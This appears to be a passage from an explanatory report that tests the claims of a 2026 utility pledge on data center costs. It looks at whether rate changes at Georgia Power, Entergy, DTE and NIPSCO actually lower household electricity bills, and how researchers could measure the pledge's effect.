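The $1.7 billion in savings comes from a separate agreement in December 2025. The commission let Georgia Power add about 9,900 megawatts of generation, mostly for data centers and other large customers. In return, the utility promised to use its next rate case to pass on at least $556 million a year in benefits from large customers' payments, or $8.50 a month for a typical household (Georgia Power, *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers*, 2025). Over three years, that comes to $1.67 billion, slightly less than the White House's figure.

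These savings do not begin until 2029, although the White House wrote that Southern Company was "delivering" them. The commission also describes the $8.50 as "downward pressure" on bills, so bills could still rise. If other costs added $15 to a household's monthly bill in 2029, for example, the bill would rise by $6.50.

The commission's staff at first opposed most of the plan, warning in November 2025 that it could add $20 or more to monthly residential bills because signed contracts supported only a fraction of the new plants (AJC, 2025). They changed their position after Georgia Power agreed to cover the risk from 2029 through 2031 (Cobb County Courier, *Georgia Power's plan for powering data centers*). That guarantee lasts three years, but a gas plant can run for several decades. The commission says it would have time to alter or cancel projects if the data centers do not sign contracts.

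Georgia Power's customers got a bill cut of about $50 a year in June 2026. The cut came from cases on fuel and storm costs, not from data centers, according to Georgia Power's *We're Lowering Rates for Our Customers*. Krugman's *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last* (2026) reported that the utility's filings left room for it to pass data center costs on to consumers.

In August, after signing the pledge, Georgia Power raised its estimate of the benefit to a typical household in 2029 to $180 a year. This is the largest new promise to households among the White House's examples, but the utility attributes it to contracts with large customers. The same month, commission staff approved the utility's contract to supply a $20 billion OpenAI data center, adding protections for other customers even though both companies had already signed the pledge. Kann and Swartz (2026)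 reported in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that critics still saw work to be done.

### Entergy's savings in Mississippi and Louisiana

Entergy made its first data center agreement in Mississippi in 2024. On March 5, 2026, the day after the technology companies signed the pledge, Entergy announced about $5 billion in savings over 20 years across three states, including more than $2 billion in Mississippi. The White House credits the Mississippi savings to Amazon alone, but Entergy's estimate also includes other data centers.

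Mississippi has the clearest example of savings that have reached bills. In summer 2026, Entergy said data center revenue was a primary reason its rates there did not rise by $4.87 a month in July. It also asked to cut rates by 41 cents from October, partly because of that revenue. The projected saving of $2 billion over 20 years would average about $18 a month for each of the utility's 459,000 customers, including businesses, so most of it is still to come.

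Outsiders cannot check these figures. *In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a report for Earthjustice and another environmental group, says that a 2024 Mississippi law limited the state commission's role in approving data center projects and keeps key filings confidential. The report estimates that ratepayers had paid about $38 million toward investments for data centers by March 2026 and would have paid $74 million by the end of the year. It acknowledges considerable uncertainty, and the data centers may be covering some or all of these costs through payments that the public cannot see.

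The disagreement is largely about why Entergy is building new gas plants. Entergy calculates other customers' savings by subtracting the extra cost of serving a data center from what it expects the data center to pay. In a hypothetical example, a data center pays $150 million a year and needs new lines that cost $50 million a year, so other customers save $100 million. Suppose the utility also builds a gas plant that costs $120 million a year. If the plant replaces an old one that was closing anyway, other customers still save $100 million. If the utility needs the plant only because of the data center, the extra cost is $170 million and other customers lose $20 million.

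Entergy says it has to replace plants that are half a century old and that data centers are helping to pay for this. Glaser Schoff and colleagues call it "a strong claim that requires evidence" to say Entergy would have built the new plants anyway. Entergy could largely settle the matter by publishing its plans for a future without data centers.

For Louisiana, the White House claimed only that Meta pays all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data center. Connection is a small part of the project. In August 2025, the state commission also approved three new gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts, and environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected (S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025)).

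In March, Entergy estimated benefits for Louisiana of about $800 million over 20 years. It later announced a second agreement with Meta and, by its own estimate, put the total benefits of the two at about $2.65 billion, or about $130 million a year. This is probably the source of the $2.6 billion that Governor Jeff Landry cited at the White House's July event.

### Rate changes since July

Signers have continued to ask for higher rates since July. The table shows what four of the utilities above requested, received or had in place between July and early December 2026.

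| Utility | Rate change | Effect on a typical household | Connection to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTE | $474.3 million increase, still pending | 9.7% more | DTE offers to pause later requests if Oracle's campus opens on time |
| NIPSCO | $38 million charge for running a coal plant, requested by August | Not given | The cost comes from an order to keep the plant open |
| NIPSCO | $57.5 million savings plan, proposed in October | About $5 a month less for 18 months | Tied to data center development |
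| Entergy Mississippi | Annual rate plan, approved for July | No increase | Entergy says data center revenue was a primary reason |
| Georgia Power | Base rate freeze continues | No change in base rates | Georgia Power calls growth in large customers a key reason |

DTE filed its request in April, before it signed the pledge and only months after the commission approved a 4.1% increase for households. Another 9.7% would add about $14.50 to a monthly bill of $150. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that DTE might not ask for another increase for at least two years if it received a "constructive" decision and Oracle's campus came online by the end of 2027. Nessel, who is opposing DTE in the case, called this offer "a ransom note".

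It is unclear how much of the $474.3 million increase DTE attributes to data centers. The offer to pause suggests the company sees Oracle mainly as a source of revenue. If Oracle does contribute $300 million a year, that would cover about 63% of an increase this size. In August, Nessel asked the commission to cut the request by 71% (White, 2026, *AG Nessel asks MPSC to cut DTE's proposed $474 million rate hike*), which would leave about $138 million.

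Unrelated costs can quickly cancel out the savings from data centers. NIPSCO wants its customers to pay $38 million for the first three months of keeping its coal plant open, about 40% of what data centers are supposed to save them in a year. Bonilla Muñiz (2026) reported in *NIPSCO seeks $38M from customers for first 3 months* that Indiana's regulators rejected the utility's $741 million plan to improve transmission. That decision may save customers more over the next few years than the data center credits do.

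Another Indiana case shows why it is hard to measure data centers' share of a rate increase. AES Indiana has proposed higher rates while planning to serve a Google data center, and the state commission will review how the project affects the proposal. Customers could start paying the higher rate before the review ends (Cassel, 2026, *Customers could pay higher AES rate before state could possibly reverse it*). An expert told Paullin (2026, *Are data centers really paying their share?*) that regional grid upgrades are harder to assign than local ones.

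### National prices and forecasts

In mid-July 2026, data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics showed that average electricity prices had risen 4% in 12 months, faster than overall inflation, although the increase had slowed in the latest month (Plautz and colleagues). The figure includes every cause of higher prices and covers the period before the utilities signed, so it is only a starting point for judging the pledge.

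Politicians and advocates have cited much larger increases. The environmental group Climate Power said on July 23 that prices had risen 18% since Trump took office, The Current reported. Representative Kathy Castor said bills had risen more than 18% in a year and a half, according to her office. If prices rose only 4% in the last 12 of those months, they must have risen about 13% in the first six. The season may explain part of this, since electricity usually costs more in summer than in January, and more air conditioning also raises bills.

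Electricity prices were rising well before the pledge. At the July event, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they rose nearly 30% under the Biden administration, which is almost 7% a year over four years.

The consulting firm ICF projects that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak and Daly. A $150 monthly bill would rise to between $172.50 and $210. Over four years, that is an increase of about 3.6% to 8.8% a year. The increase Wright described falls between those two rates. The projection covers all growth in electricity demand, not just growth from data centers.

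The Lawrence Berkeley research on past prices is more encouraging. It found that prices generally fell through 2025 in the states where data center demand grew most.

### How growing demand can both lower and raise bills

These findings are compatible because they cover different periods and measure different things. Data centers that used spare capacity could have held rates down until 2025, while those that need new plants and lines could still raise bills by 2030.

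A utility's average price can also fall when household prices don't. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours to households at 17 cents each, and then a data center buys another 500 million at 8 cents. The average price falls to 14 cents, but households still pay 17.

A household's bill can rise even when a utility's claim of savings is true. In another invented example, a household pays $150 a month. Storm repairs and old equipment add $10, and data centers add $6 by driving up the market price of power. The data centers' payments toward fixed costs reduce the bill by $9, which brings it to $157. The utility can correctly say that these payments saved the household $9, and a consumer advocate can correctly say that data centers cost it $6 through the market. Data centers save the household $3 overall, but its bill still rises by $7 because repairs and old equipment added $10.

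Most of the White House's examples, like the $9 here, count only the payments from data centers. They leave out any effect on regional power prices or shared transmission lines.

### What would show that the pledge worked?

A good test would compare household rates at utilities that signed with rates at similar utilities that did not, before and after July 2026. Suppose rates had risen at the same pace in both groups for years, then rose 4% for signers and 6% for the others over the two years after the pledge. The pledge might explain the two-percentage-point difference, but researchers would also need to adjust for fuel costs, storms, new state laws and the number of data centers each utility serves.

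The White House's examples rely mostly on the companies' own estimates of what customers would have paid without the data centers. Those estimates would be the same whether or not the pledge existed, so they do not show whether it has changed household bills.

It is too early to run the full test. A rate case can take most of a year, and the federal government usually publishes its detailed annual data on utilities' sales and revenue the following autumn. The first full year after the July signing is 2027, so the data for that year will probably come out in late 2028.

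A fair comparison group will also be hard to find. Most large investor-owned utilities have signed, and the biggest exceptions serve parts of the Northeast with relatively few very large data centers. Utilities that already protected their customers may also have been more willing to sign, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. Cooperatives offer a better comparison because about 700 have not signed, but many serve no data centers.

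Contracts and tariffs could provide evidence sooner than bills. Researchers could list the utilities that had no large-load tariff in July 2026 and check whether signers filed one sooner than non-signers, or asked for higher minimum charges and more collateral. They could also compare each signer's contracts from before and after it joined, although they would need utilities or regulators to share the confidential ones.
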